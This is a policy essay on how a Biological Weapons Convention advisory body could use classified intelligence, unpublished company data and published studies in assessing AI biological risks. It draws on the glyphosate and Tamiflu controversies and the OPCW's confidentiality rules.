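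Biology assessments might be easier to declassify than nuclear ones. Governments hold most of the secrets of nuclear weapon design, and even a test question can reveal one, but much of the relevant biology is already in journals. Like a developer, a government could release a trial's design and results without the most dangerous questions or anything it had learned from spies.

### A warning without its evidence

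In December 2026 the US government gave the public urgent technical advice but kept the reasons secret. On the 2nd, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Yet the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Its guidance listed several common methods to remove but did not identify any as broken.

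The British prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment the next day, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's cybersecurity agency, called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels and that Whitehouse referred questions about its origin to the NSA. Britain kept its existing timetable, which requires the most important systems to switch by the end of 2030. Two close allies with at least some of the same information had given different advice about how quickly to switch, and outsiders could not tell which was right.

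People filled the gap with guesses, several of which Soghoian (2026) collected in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, studied which methods the NSA wanted removed and inferred that somebody might have found a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Another expert had heard something similar from a source. A former NSA official said people were reading too much into the advice. Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

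On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods. They also said they were bringing forward the migration of their own systems, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

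That last detail is the best public evidence that the threat is serious, because moving a large company's encryption in a hurry is expensive. It doesn't show which systems are at risk, but it is much harder to fake than a press release expressing concern. An advisory body that received a state's secret warning about an AI model's biological risks could look for similar evidence, such as whether the state had restricted the model at home or bought more vaccine.

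Valsorda's inference, right or wrong, illustrates a different problem, which is that advice based on a secret can reveal part of the secret. If the BWC's advisers suddenly recommended that DNA-synthesis companies check orders for one obscure type of sequence, readers, including some who might want to do harm, would wonder why.

The encryption advice was also unusually easy to accept. Most large organisations already planned to switch encryption methods because of quantum computers, so officials were asking them to switch sooner. An advisory body that wanted states to restrict a type of biological design tool would face opposition from many of them, and asking them to take its word would do little to persuade them.

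### What a state could share

A state could most easily give the advisory body a conclusion without the evidence behind it, such as "we assess that current models substantially help untrained people". Britain could accept such a conclusion from the NSA because the two countries have shared intelligence for decades and Britain had a classified channel for the details. Russia's and Iran's nominees would have neither reason to accept it. They could block it from the agreed findings, and if Russia offered the opposite conclusion, the committee would have no way to choose between them. It could only print each statement under the name of the state that made it.

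A declassified summary gives the experts more information, but somebody has to decide what to cut, and caveats are easily lost. The US Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that the public version of the October 2002 assessment of Iraq had dropped qualifications that appeared in the secret one. NNSA avoided some of this problem by writing its list for Anthropic to read from the start. A defence laboratory could similarly design part of a biological test for release, preferably using an open-weight model so that a laboratory in another country could repeat it. Of the four forms discussed here, this kind of summary suits a consensus body best, because a sceptical member could ask for the test to be repeated instead of only objecting.

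Briefing only the members with security clearance might work for a committee of allies, but states decide whom to trust with their secrets. An American briefing might include the British and Canadian members of the Reporting Committee but would certainly exclude an Iranian member. When the committee tried to agree on its findings, members who had not been briefed would have to take their colleagues' word or refuse consensus. The BWC draft has no rules for handling secret material that would ease this problem.

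A briefing may also keep the committee's best-informed members from speaking publicly. Soghoian understood that the cryptographers who knew about the December discoveries had promised secrecy and risked losing access if they spoke. A virologist who had been briefed might have to avoid saying things they had worked out from published papers, in case someone thought the information came from the briefing.

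The remaining option is to share nothing, which most states will probably do most of the time. This protects their secrets and limits the committee's report to evidence that others can check. But the report may state a false conclusion with confidence, and a government that knows it is false could let the mistake stand for years. The government might also tell its nominee to resist a reassuring sentence without explaining why, which everyone else would see as ordinary obstruction.

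States could also treat intelligence as a lead, as in Iraq, where the British did not have to prove that a site was suspicious before UNMOVIC inspected it. A state that had learned something from a classified test could suggest a question to the advisers, such as whether AI agents can now operate a certain kind of design tool without expert help. A university or national institute would then test this on a model it had access to, and the state would not have to reveal how it knew. This could work well for capabilities that open models share. It would be little use for intelligence about a group seeking weapons, which no laboratory can confirm, and a state acting in bad faith could waste many of the committee's few working days on false leads.

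### The case for listening

Iraq is the obvious example of intelligence misleading the world about weapons, but Sverdlovsk is a reason not to ignore intelligence. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in that Soviet city. The US government suspected an accident at a military laboratory, which would have meant the Soviet Union was violating the BWC. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found their account plausible. The US government was right. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and in 1994 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the Soviet explanation plausible, published evidence that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

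A scientific advisory body limited to open sources in the 1980s could easily have endorsed the meat story. A body with the same limit might make a similar mistake about AI. If a state's intelligence service caught a group using a model to plan an attack, the advisers would learn more about the risk from that case than from another benchmark, and it would be odd for them to refuse the evidence because its source was secret.

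From the outside, the claims about Sverdlovsk and Curveball's laboratories looked much alike, because in both cases a confident government accused an adversary on evidence it would not fully share. Scientists settled the Sverdlovsk question 13 years after the outbreak by going there, interviewing families and mapping where people had been. This history is a good reason for the advisers to listen to states, but it doesn't justify adopting what they hear as a finding.

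They could put secret claims in a separate part of the report, each under the name of the state that made it, with that state's answers to standard questions about whether its own staff tested the model, how many independent sources it has, and what it has done in response. The question about sources matters especially when allies agree. Britain and the United States both warned about encryption in December, but Britain had heard about the discovery from the United States. A committee that counted them as two sources would make a mistake that intelligence agencies are supposed to avoid.

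A state that gives the committee a secret assessment should also have to promise to correct it if it proves wrong. The CIA formally withdrew Curveball's reporting in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

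## Published studies against unpublished company data: glyphosate and Tamiflu

An advisory body that distrusted secret evidence could limit itself to published studies. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), works this way. A group of pesticide experts that the WHO convenes with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) also reads companies' unpublished studies. The two bodies assessed glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, in 2015 and 2016, and their conclusions seemed to contradict each other.

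### Two verdicts on one weedkiller

IARC brought together 17 experts from 11 countries in March 2015. After considering about 1,000 studies and other sources, they classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". They found limited evidence of cancer in people, sufficient evidence in laboratory animals, and strong evidence that glyphosate is genotoxic, meaning it damages genetic material (IARC, 2015).

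The Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues met for five days in May 2016. It concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people through their diet, and unlikely to be genotoxic at the doses they would get from food, according to WHO's *Food safety* (2016).

Both conclusions could be right, because IARC judges hazard, which is whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure, while the residues meeting judged the risk from the amounts people eat. Australia's pesticide regulator, the APVMA, warns in *What is the IARC?* that the two kinds of assessment cannot be directly compared. Kabat (2019), in *Who's Afraid of Roundup?*, objects that IARC considers evidence of a hazard no matter how irrelevant it is to actual human exposure. That is a good reason to read IARC's labels carefully, but farm workers who spray glyphosate are exposed to much more of it than people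 who eat the crop.

The difference in the question probably explains much of the disagreement. *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions* (Benbrook, 2019) compares IARC with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which considers glyphosate "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". Like the residues meeting, the EPA concentrated on diet. Benbrook concedes that IARC would probably not have chosen "probably carcinogenic" if it had limited its review in a similar way. Since 2016 Benbrook has been an expert witness for people suing over Roundup, so the concession carries weight.

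The evidence mattered more on genotoxicity. The residues meeting gave most weight to tests in which living mammals swallowed the chemical, and less to tests on distantly related species such as caimans. It also had unpublished studies that IARC lacked. Outsiders had to trust how the meeting's experts read those studies, and the WHO keeps the experts' declarations of interests confidential.

The BWC's advisers would face the same confusion unless they said which question they were answering. A test showing that a model can supply a missing step in weapons work identifies a hazard. To estimate the risk, the advisers would also need to know who might attempt the work and how many of the remaining steps those people could manage.

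### The company studies IARC set aside

IARC set aside seven company studies, three in mice and four in rats, because of its rule about public data. A review article had summarised the studies and put the tumour counts in an online supplement. According to IARC's full report, its experts could not evaluate the studies because the article and supplement lacked details such as the statistical methods, the reasons for the doses and the animals' survival.

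The four rat studies reported no significant increase in tumours, but two of the three mouse studies did. In one, malignant lymphoma appeared in 10 of 50 untreated males and 19 of 50 males on the highest dose. In the other, lymphoma rose from none of 51 males to five, and one type of lung cancer from five to 11. These unpublished company results might therefore have strengthened IARC's case against glyphosate.

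IARC did use other company studies, because official documents had made enough of the details public. In a mouse study submitted to the EPA, with about 50 males in each group, kidney tumours occurred in one untreated male and in none, one and three males at the low, middle and high doses. These tumours are very rare in untreated mice. An earlier report of the residues meeting contained another study, in which four of 50 males on the highest dose developed a cancer of the blood vessels and no other males did. Competent experts can disagree about numbers this small, but part of the evidence against glyphosate came from the companies' own studies.

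An advisory body that received private results could make them useful to others in the same way, by publishing the test design and the main figures. A summary without these would be much less useful.

### Counting positive tests

Benbrook also counted the genotoxicity tests that the EPA and IARC had cited in their main tables. The EPA relied mostly on tests that companies had commissioned to get their products approved. Only one of the 95 company tests was positive, compared with 89 of the 122 published tests. The table below regroups Benbrook's figures by type of test.

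| Type of test | Positive company tests | Positive published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mutations in bacteria | 0 of 51 | 1 of 7 |
| Micronuclei, a sign of chromosome damage, in living mammals | 1 of 29 | 10 of 20 |
| Direct DNA damage | 0 of 2 | 59 of 68 |
| Other tests | 0 of 13 | 19 of 27 |
| All tests | 1 of 95 | 89 of 122 |

More than half of the company tests were for mutations in bacteria. The EPA requires only one such test for an active ingredient, but companies kept running them after it was widely known that glyphosate almost always passes, partly because several companies sold their own versions of the product and needed their own data. Academic researchers preferred tests for direct DNA damage, which companies ran only twice.

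The choice of test doesn't explain the whole gap, because companies and academics also got very different results from the micronucleus test. Benbrook suggests that companies more readily dismiss a positive result in their reports, for example by arguing that the dose was excessive. Academics may leave negative results unpublished. Nobody knows how many tests either group has not disclosed, so the two sets of results could be skewed in opposite directions, and combining them would not necessarily correct the error.

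Counting the tests also gives each one equal weight. By Benbrook's figures, 64 of the 118 tests in IARC's main tables used organisms other than mammals, and regulators usually consider such tests less relevant to people. Many of the published tests used the complete weedkiller, with its other ingredients, while the EPA focused on glyphosate alone. The count is good evidence that the choice of sources can largely determine how alarming the raw results look, but weak evidence about whether glyphosate causes cancer.

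In 2019 the EPA called its own cancer evaluation of glyphosate "more robust" than IARC's and noted that IARC considers only published data. Bayer, which bought Roundup's original maker, Monsanto, has quoted the passage. The EPA did have more data, but 51 bacterial tests with the same result add little to the first few. An AI developer could likewise send the advisers dozens of easy benchmarks and no trial with human participants, so they should not judge the evidence by its volume.

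### A published review with hidden company writers

Publication doesn't guarantee independence either. In 2000 the scientists Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review concluding that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". Other papers cited it 614 times. In 2017 a lawsuit made public an email in which a Monsanto employee proposed cutting the cost of a new paper by having the company write it and outside scientists "just edit & sign their names". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review that way.

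The journal retracted the review in November 2025, as Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reported. Its editor cited Monsanto employees' apparent role as unacknowledged co-writers and criticised the authors for basing their conclusion about cancer on Monsanto's unpublished studies when other studies existed. The retraction notice also raised the possibility of undisclosed payments from Monsanto, according to Nestle (2026).

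Bayer replied that the article's acknowledgements had thanked Monsanto's scientists. In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (2026), the toxicologists Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues called on the journal to reverse its decision. The retraction doesn't show that glyphosate is dangerous, because an article with hidden authors can still reach a correct conclusion. But readers had counted the article as independent support for Monsanto's position when it was largely Monsanto's own account. The EPA said its next assessment would not rely on the article, according to The New Lede's *Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

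The delay is almost as troubling as the ghostwriting. The emails had been public for eight years, but the editor told Retraction Watch that nobody had complained directly to the journal until the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes did in July 2025. A BWC body that relied on published papers about AI would need to find out who chose the tests, supplied the model and wrote the text, and check again when it updated its report.

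### The full reports on Tamiflu

Before the 2009 flu pandemic, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu, an antiviral drug made by the Swiss company Roche. The US health department said the drug would reduce hospital admissions and save lives. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traced most, and perhaps all, such claims to one 2003 analysis that combined ten of Roche's trials.

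The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew about the same trials and concluded that they had not shown any reduction in complications. It made Roche say so on the label but never publicly challenged the other US agencies that claimed greater benefits. National AI institutes could create the same problem if they had better evidence than the advisers and did not correct a mistaken report.

Doshi and colleagues were reviewing Tamiflu for Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence, when they asked Roche for its data in 2009. Roche offered a confidentiality agreement that covered everything it disclosed and also forbade the reviewers to mention that the agreement existed. They refused because they could not have explained where their conclusions came from. An advisory body might reasonably keep some data secret, but it too should refuse to hide the existence of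 a confidentiality agreement. METR's agreement with Anthropic is much better in this respect.

In December 2009 Roche publicly promised to release the "full study reports" of the ten trials within days. These reports, which companies write for regulators, can run to thousands of pages and include the trial's plan, analysis and detailed results. Roche supplied about 3,200 pages, and the reviewers did not immediately realise that much was missing. Over the next year and a half, Roche defended withholding the rest by citing patient confidentiality and intellectual property, saying that the reviewers already had what they needed, and questioning the independence of some of them. Patient confidentiality is a serious concern, but it is hard to see how it could apply to a trial's plan.

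The reviewers got further by asking the European Medicines Agency, which in 2011 released tens of thousands of pages under its freedom of information rules. Even that agency lacked the full reports for at least 15 trials, apparently because it had never asked for them. *Roche responds* (Cohen, 2012) reports that Roche also confirmed the WHO did not have the full dataset when it advised governments about the drug. The advisory body should therefore not assume that a regulator has seen everything a company holds.

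Roche renewed its promise in 2013, apparently still with conditions (Medical Xpress, 2013). By 2014 the Cochrane team had 107 full reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza, from the two manufacturers and the European regulator. The reports became public on 9 April 2014.

The review's abstract, reproduced by Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, covers 20 Tamiflu trials with 9,623 participants. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The 2003 analysis had proposed that Tamiflu reduced hospital admissions, but the Cochrane team found no significant effect, and its estimate was compatible with a rise or fall of almost one percentage point. Tamiflu reduced self-reported pneumonia by one percentage point, but this effect was not significant in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form.

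Tamiflu also caused nausea in about one in 28 adults who took it and vomiting in about one in 22. Doshi and colleagues had already found serious adverse events in trials whose published papers reported none.

Roche's American subsidiary, Genentech, complained in its *Response to Cochrane's Review of Tamiflu Clinical Data* that the team had used only 20 of the 77 available trials and ignored observational studies and data on individual patients. The first complaint is weak, because the review was limited to placebo-controlled trials. Roche had earlier told the reviewers that many of the other trials were drug-absorption studies in healthy volunteers and unlikely to be useful.

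The complaint about individual patients is stronger. A 2015 analysis in *The Lancet* by Joanna Dobson and colleagues, which Roche had helped to fund, used patient-level data from Roche's trials and found fewer hospital admissions among adults with confirmed flu who took Tamiflu. A larger meta-analysis by Ryan Hanula and colleagues in 2023 found no significant reduction in admissions among outpatients. The full reports did not settle the argument, but they gave people outside Roche enough information to take part in it. CEBM noted that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention kept recommending the drugs after the 2014 review.

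### How much publication leaves out

Tamiflu might have been an unusually bad case. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and colleagues measured the problem across a class of drugs by comparing the FDA's files with the medical journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA's files included the failures because companies had to register their trials with the agency if they wanted to use them to support an application.

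The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of these appeared in a journal. Of the other 36, the companies and researchers left 22 unpublished, presented 11 as if they were positive, and published only three as negative or questionable. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51 per cent. The published results also made the drugs look 32 per cent more effective on average, although each drug still did better than a placebo overall.

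Even a published trial leaves out much of what an assessor needs. Germany's health technology institute checked how fully different documents described trials' methods and results. Full study reports gave complete information on 90 per cent of the items it checked, and journal articles on only 46 per cent, according to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*.

Nobody can yet repeat Turner's calculation for AI and biology, because no outsider has a list of every test developers have started. The Model Reports that developers send to the European Commission come closest to such a list, but developers write them after seeing the results.

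### What published research can show about AI

Published studies of open-weight models are the easiest to trust, because critics can repeat them without anyone's permission. The Cochrane team needed more than four years to get Roche's reports, but a laboratory that doubted AISI's findings about open protein models could download a model and start work the same day. The weights also stay the same after release, so another laboratory could repeat the test years later.

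Researchers can also test the public versions of closed models through ordinary accounts. These tests can show whether a company's safeguards work for ordinary customers, but refusals make them a poor measure of the model's knowledge. The results can also go out of date without warning, as SecureBio's tracking showed. A critic who failed to reproduce an older result might not know whether the original test was wrong or the company had changed the model.

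The most useful open studies for the advisers are trials in which people do laboratory work. In one such trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that together resembled a virology project. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group.

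That result is only somewhat reassuring, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate difference in completion. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made no difference or may have more than doubled a novice's chances.

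AISI found that models greatly helped novices to write protocols. This sounds much more worrying than Hong's result, but writing protocols is planning the work, and Hong's participants had to carry it out. Hong and colleagues also published enough detail for readers to see how uncertain their result is, while AISI's public summary of its own laboratory studies does not. I would give Hong's trial more weight as evidence about the models it tested.

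But those models are now old. The participants did their work between June and August 2025, so the paper was at least six months behind when it appeared and about 16 months behind by December 2026. Developers had released several stronger models in the meantime. A trial of this kind takes months to run, so some delay is unavoidable even if the researchers don't publish in a journal. ReproBAIT did not involve human participants, but by the time it appeared in October 2026, OpenAI had already replaced the model it tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-6 Astra.

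Researchers sometimes delay publication for good reasons. In 2023 a Microsoft team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz found that AI protein design could help dangerous orders get past DNA-synthesis companies' screening software. The team worked with the companies to improve the software and published its results in *Science* in October 2025, with the most sensitive material available only to vetted applicants. A committee that read only the open literature would have learned about the weakness two years late. The delay probably made people safer, but any report the committee wrote during it would have overstated how well screening worked.

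Published research provides the least evidence about models that developers have not released. Tests of unreleased models revealed the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in December 2026, and no academic could have found them by studying the versions on sale. If such a model had made a comparable advance in biology, no open paper about it would appear until the developer allowed one. To avoid false reassurance, the advisers could at least name the model and the month of testing beside every published result they cite, and list the newer models to which the result may not apply.

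They could also ask developers, institutes and universities to register trials with human participants before starting them, as Hong and colleagues did. The BWC's Implementation Support Unit could post the list online without hazardous details. If a trial on the list never led to a paper, the advisers would know whom to ask about it.

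## The OPCW's confidentiality rules and whether they could cover AI models

With a public register of trials, the BWC's advisers would know what evidence a company held, but the company could still refuse to show it to them. It might agree under better confidentiality rules, and the BWC could copy the OPCW's. The OPCW has handled the secrets of chemical companies and armed forces since 1997, under rules far more detailed than the BWC draft's provision for closed sessions.

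The OPCW's confidentiality principles are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. The procedures are in a separate confidentiality policy, which the OPCW has revised several times since adopting it (OPCW, 2017).

### Who classifies information and who may read it

A state that gives the OPCW information decides whether that information is confidential and how sensitive it is. The Director-General can also treat information as confidential if a leak would probably damage the state the information refers to or the working of the treaty. If a state provides unmarked information that looks confidential, the Director-General gives it a provisional confidentiality level and asks the state to confirm that level.

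| Level | Expected effect of a leak | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to the treaty, a state or a company | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished details of production processes, inspection reports |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples from a site, process diagrams, lists of customers |

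The OPCW policy covers information from states, inspections and the organisation's own staff. It has no procedure for a company that submits information on its own behalf. If the BWC adopted the same rules, OpenAI would have to send its test results through the American government, which would choose their confidentiality level. OpenAI could not lower that level later, because doing so requires the written consent of the state that supplied the document.

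A document's classification level determines how staff must handle it, but not who may read it. People at the OPCW may see a file only if they need it for their work, whatever their rank. But every member state automatically qualifies for the data it needs to be sure that the others are complying, including their annual declarations. A Highly Protected document can therefore still go to every member, so the highest marking might not limit a developer's file to a few readers.

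Each employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after they leave, and the treaty's ban on disclosure continues after that. The OPCW gives a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to read confidential information about activities on its territory. Staff record who has opened each file. Anyone copying a Highly Protected document must number the copies and generally needs a senior colleague's permission. As far as verification allows, staff store papers under codes that hide the plant's name.

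### Managed access

A chemical plant may have secrets unrelated to weapons. When inspectors arrive, the host state can tell them which equipment, documents or areas it considers sensitive. It can also take steps to protect these, as long as it still demonstrates that it is complying with the treaty.

These protections go furthest in a challenge inspection, which one member requests because it suspects another of violating the treaty. Under what the treaty calls managed access, the hosts may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. They may ask the inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of entering them all, and may limit the analysis of samples to whether banned or controlled chemicals are present. If they withhold something, they must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way. No state has ever requested a challenge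 inspection, so nobody knows how well this would work in a real dispute.

The OPCW policy also deals with what inspectors might carry out of a plant by accident. They may have to change their clothes, clean their instruments or leave part of an instrument behind. Sensitive plans can stay locked up at the plant, where inspectors read them during the visit, so the OPCW does not have to classify or store them.

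An AI company could adopt much of this. Advisers could read evaluation transcripts on a company computer in a company room, and take away only notes the company had checked. The company could hide details of its computing and training. The advisers could choose 50 transcripts at random, as inspectors choose buildings, so that the company could not pick the most flattering ones. Random selection would work only if the pool included every transcript.

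A host state cannot keep a fact out of OPCW inspectors' preliminary findings if the inspectors still consider it relevant to compliance after consulting the state. Advisers would not have this power. An AI company that let them in voluntarily could conceal whatever it liked, and they could only report that it had done so.

### What the OPCW's science advisers may see

Members of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board may use classified documents. Rule 9 of the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011) requires them to sign individual secrecy agreements with the Director-General and to handle confidential papers much as staff do. Only staff with specific clearance may support a meeting that considers such papers. The Director-General can dismiss a member who breaches confidentiality. Members are not automatically entitled to see a particular file, though, and outside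 experts are supposed to receive only the minimum they need for their task.

The BWC's negotiators appear to have worked from this document. Their October 2025 draft describes eligible members in almost the same words, with biological companies in place of chemical ones. But they kept only the opening provision of Rule 9, on closed sessions, and left out the secrecy agreements, the cleared staff and the handling procedures. The "assurances of confidentiality" elsewhere in their draft are a vague substitute. If states restored the missing parts, they would also have to write the handling manual that Rule 9 relies on.

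Rule 9 also covers temporary working groups, so the OPCW's group on AI could in principle have accepted a developer's unpublished results in confidence. There is no public record that it asked for any.

### The leak over Douma

The OPCW's best-known breach of confidentiality concerned an alleged chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two months later a website published an internal engineering assessment that conflicted with the report. According to the assessment, two gas cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft.

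The Director-General appointed outside investigators, who interviewed 29 people. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that the assessment's author, "Inspector A", had recruited university professors to help, against the team leader's instructions. Inspector A told a senior official that the professors would receive only open sources, but then gave them a USB drive containing Highly Protected material. Inspector A also corresponded with them through a personal email account and showed the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. A second inspector continued to discuss Highly Protected information with staff after leaving the organisation.

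Both inspectors refused to cooperate, and the investigators could not establish that either had sent the document to the website. The OPCW nevertheless called the breaches deliberate and serious. It promised more training, annual signed statements from staff and a review of its rules.

The dispute continued in public. In a United Nations (2020) document, one critic of the Douma report rejects the label of whistleblower, praises the OPCW's staff and calls for science and engineering to settle the matter. In its *Note Verbal* (2020), the Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW raised formal questions about the investigation and asked the OPCW to publish them on its website.

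No company lost a trade secret over Douma, but a BWC committee could easily have a similar leak. The inspectors had seen confidential evidence, disagreed with the official conclusion and wanted others to know why. A committee that allows minority views will sometimes include people in that position. The OPCW answered that Inspector A had not seen the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the outside experts' assessments. That is a good reply, but the public could not check all of that material. The BWC's advisers could reduce the temptation to leak by letting dissenters explain their disagreement in a confidential annex that every cleared member could read.

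### Penalties, disputes and liability

The Director-General must investigate if there is enough indication of a breach of confidentiality or if a member state alleges one. Current staff face disciplinary measures. A former employee may be censured in writing, banned from working for the OPCW again or stripped of financial entitlements. If a serious breach has caused damage, the Director-General can also waive the person's legal immunity so that a national court can hear the case.

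If a breach leads to a dispute between a state and the OPCW, the dispute can go to the Confidentiality Commission, a panel of 20 people with four from each of the treaty's regions. The commission tries mediation first, and its recommendations are binding only if two states in dispute agree in advance to arbitration. A company cannot bring a case itself. The commission meets every year (Melono, 2024, *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*), but it has settled no well-known dispute.

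The treaty also exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches by its staff. A company whose secret was leaked would have to seek compensation from its own government, and American law lets companies sue the United States for some harm done by inspectors. This would reassure an AI developer much less than it might a chemical company, because no court award could restore its lost lead over competitors.

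None of these measures deters a foreign intelligence service. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. The Netherlands expelled them, and Russia denied the accusation. Russia is a party to both treaties. A BWC office that held an AI company's secrets would be an even more attractive target.

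### Would better secrecy persuade a company?

The argument for copying the OPCW's rules is that companies withhold evidence because they fear leaks, and the rules prevent leaks, so companies would share more if the BWC adopted the rules.

AI companies do fear leaks, but they also have other reasons to withhold information, such as lawsuits, export controls and their reputations. A committee could keep all of a company's documents secret and still embarrass it by publishing a conclusion based on them.

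OPCW inspectors have made thousands of visits to chemical plants, and no theft of a company's trade secret through those visits has become public. This is decent evidence that the OPCW's confidentiality rules work for ordinary industrial secrets, though a company might never find out how a rival had copied its process.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that information will be shared if it can be kept safe. The OPCW (2026) reports that its secure exchange system has received 2,588 documents from member states since 2014, of which about 2,200 were classified. But most of the documents were annual declarations and amendments to them, which the treaty obliges states to submit. Chemical companies supply the figures because national laws require them to.

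The OPCW policy similarly presents secrecy as a reassurance to states that have to disclose information. A state may mark information as confidential, but not to conceal a violation. Without the duty to disclose, these rules would make sharing information safer but would not give anyone a reason to share it.

The American chemical industry had such a reason in 1997, when its main trade association supported joining the treaty. Member countries were going to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out, and the association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports. The confidentiality rules also made inspections easier to accept.

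Stronger confidentiality rules could still influence an AI developer that already had some reason to cooperate. Four developers gave METR private information in early 2026, though no law required it. A developer that has written a Model Report for the European Commission would need little extra work to prepare a report for the BWC, so the risk of a leak might be its main objection. Stronger rules could persuade companies like these to provide a written report instead of a briefing, but would probably do little to persuade a company that saw no benefit in dealing with the BWC at all.

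### The confidentiality rules in the failed BWC protocol

BWC members nearly created a confidentiality system of their own between 1995 and 2001, when they negotiated a protocol that would have set up an organisation modelled on the OPCW, with declarations, visits and investigations. The January 1999 text, in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999), borrowed much from the chemical weapons treaty, including a classification system, access based on need and a confidentiality commission.

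It was stricter in some respects. Staff secrecy agreements would have lasted for life instead of five years after employment, and the organisation would have kept records for ten years of who had opened confidential files. Particularly sensitive information could have stayed on the premises of the state that owned it, and staff would have travelled there to examine it. The organisation could not have handled any confidential information until the member states had approved the full set of rules.

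The text in square brackets covered points that negotiators had not settled, including whether states should receive one another's declarations routinely or only on request, and whether they should have to read them at the organisation's offices. One version of the text required a state's explicit consent before an outside expert could see its information, while another treated silence after 30 days as consent. Another disputed clause would have made the organisation and its staff liable to people and companies for damage from a leak. The OPCW's rules exclude such liability.

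The disagreements over confidentiality seem to have narrowed quickly. Proposals on the subject filled 12 pages of the January report but only about three of the August *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999), the next to cover it. Page counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that negotiators found the confidentiality wording easier to agree on than the visits it was meant to make acceptable.

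Drug companies objected mainly to those visits. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, which represented the large American firms, would accept investigations of specific suspicions but opposed routine visits to plants that nobody suspected. It worried about trade secrets and about bad publicity if weapons inspectors visited a vaccine factory. Secrets are especially easy to steal in biology because a few cells of a valuable production strain can grow into an unlimited supply.

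Several European governments thought managed access could deal with this. British officials had held practice inspections in the 1990s, including one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant, and judged that a site could protect its commercial secrets while answering the inspectors' questions. American industry was not persuaded. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, arguing that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk and would do little to catch cheats.

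The American government also had its own biodefence work to protect, so better confidentiality rules for companies would probably not have saved the protocol. But the episode is strong evidence against expecting too much from such rules. By 2001 negotiators had spent years drafting and could draw on the OPCW's early experience, yet the United States, the most important government involved, still cited business secrets as a reason to refuse. Unlike the chemical companies, the drug companies had little to lose if their government stayed out.

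Like the drug companies, AI developers have a most valuable secret that is easy to copy, and they would dislike being associated with biological weapons. The BWC's current proposal is in one way easier for them to accept, because nobody would visit a company without an invitation.

### Applying the rules to five kinds of AI evidence

Suppose that the BWC's members copied the OPCW's rules in full, and that a developer was willing to consider sharing five things.

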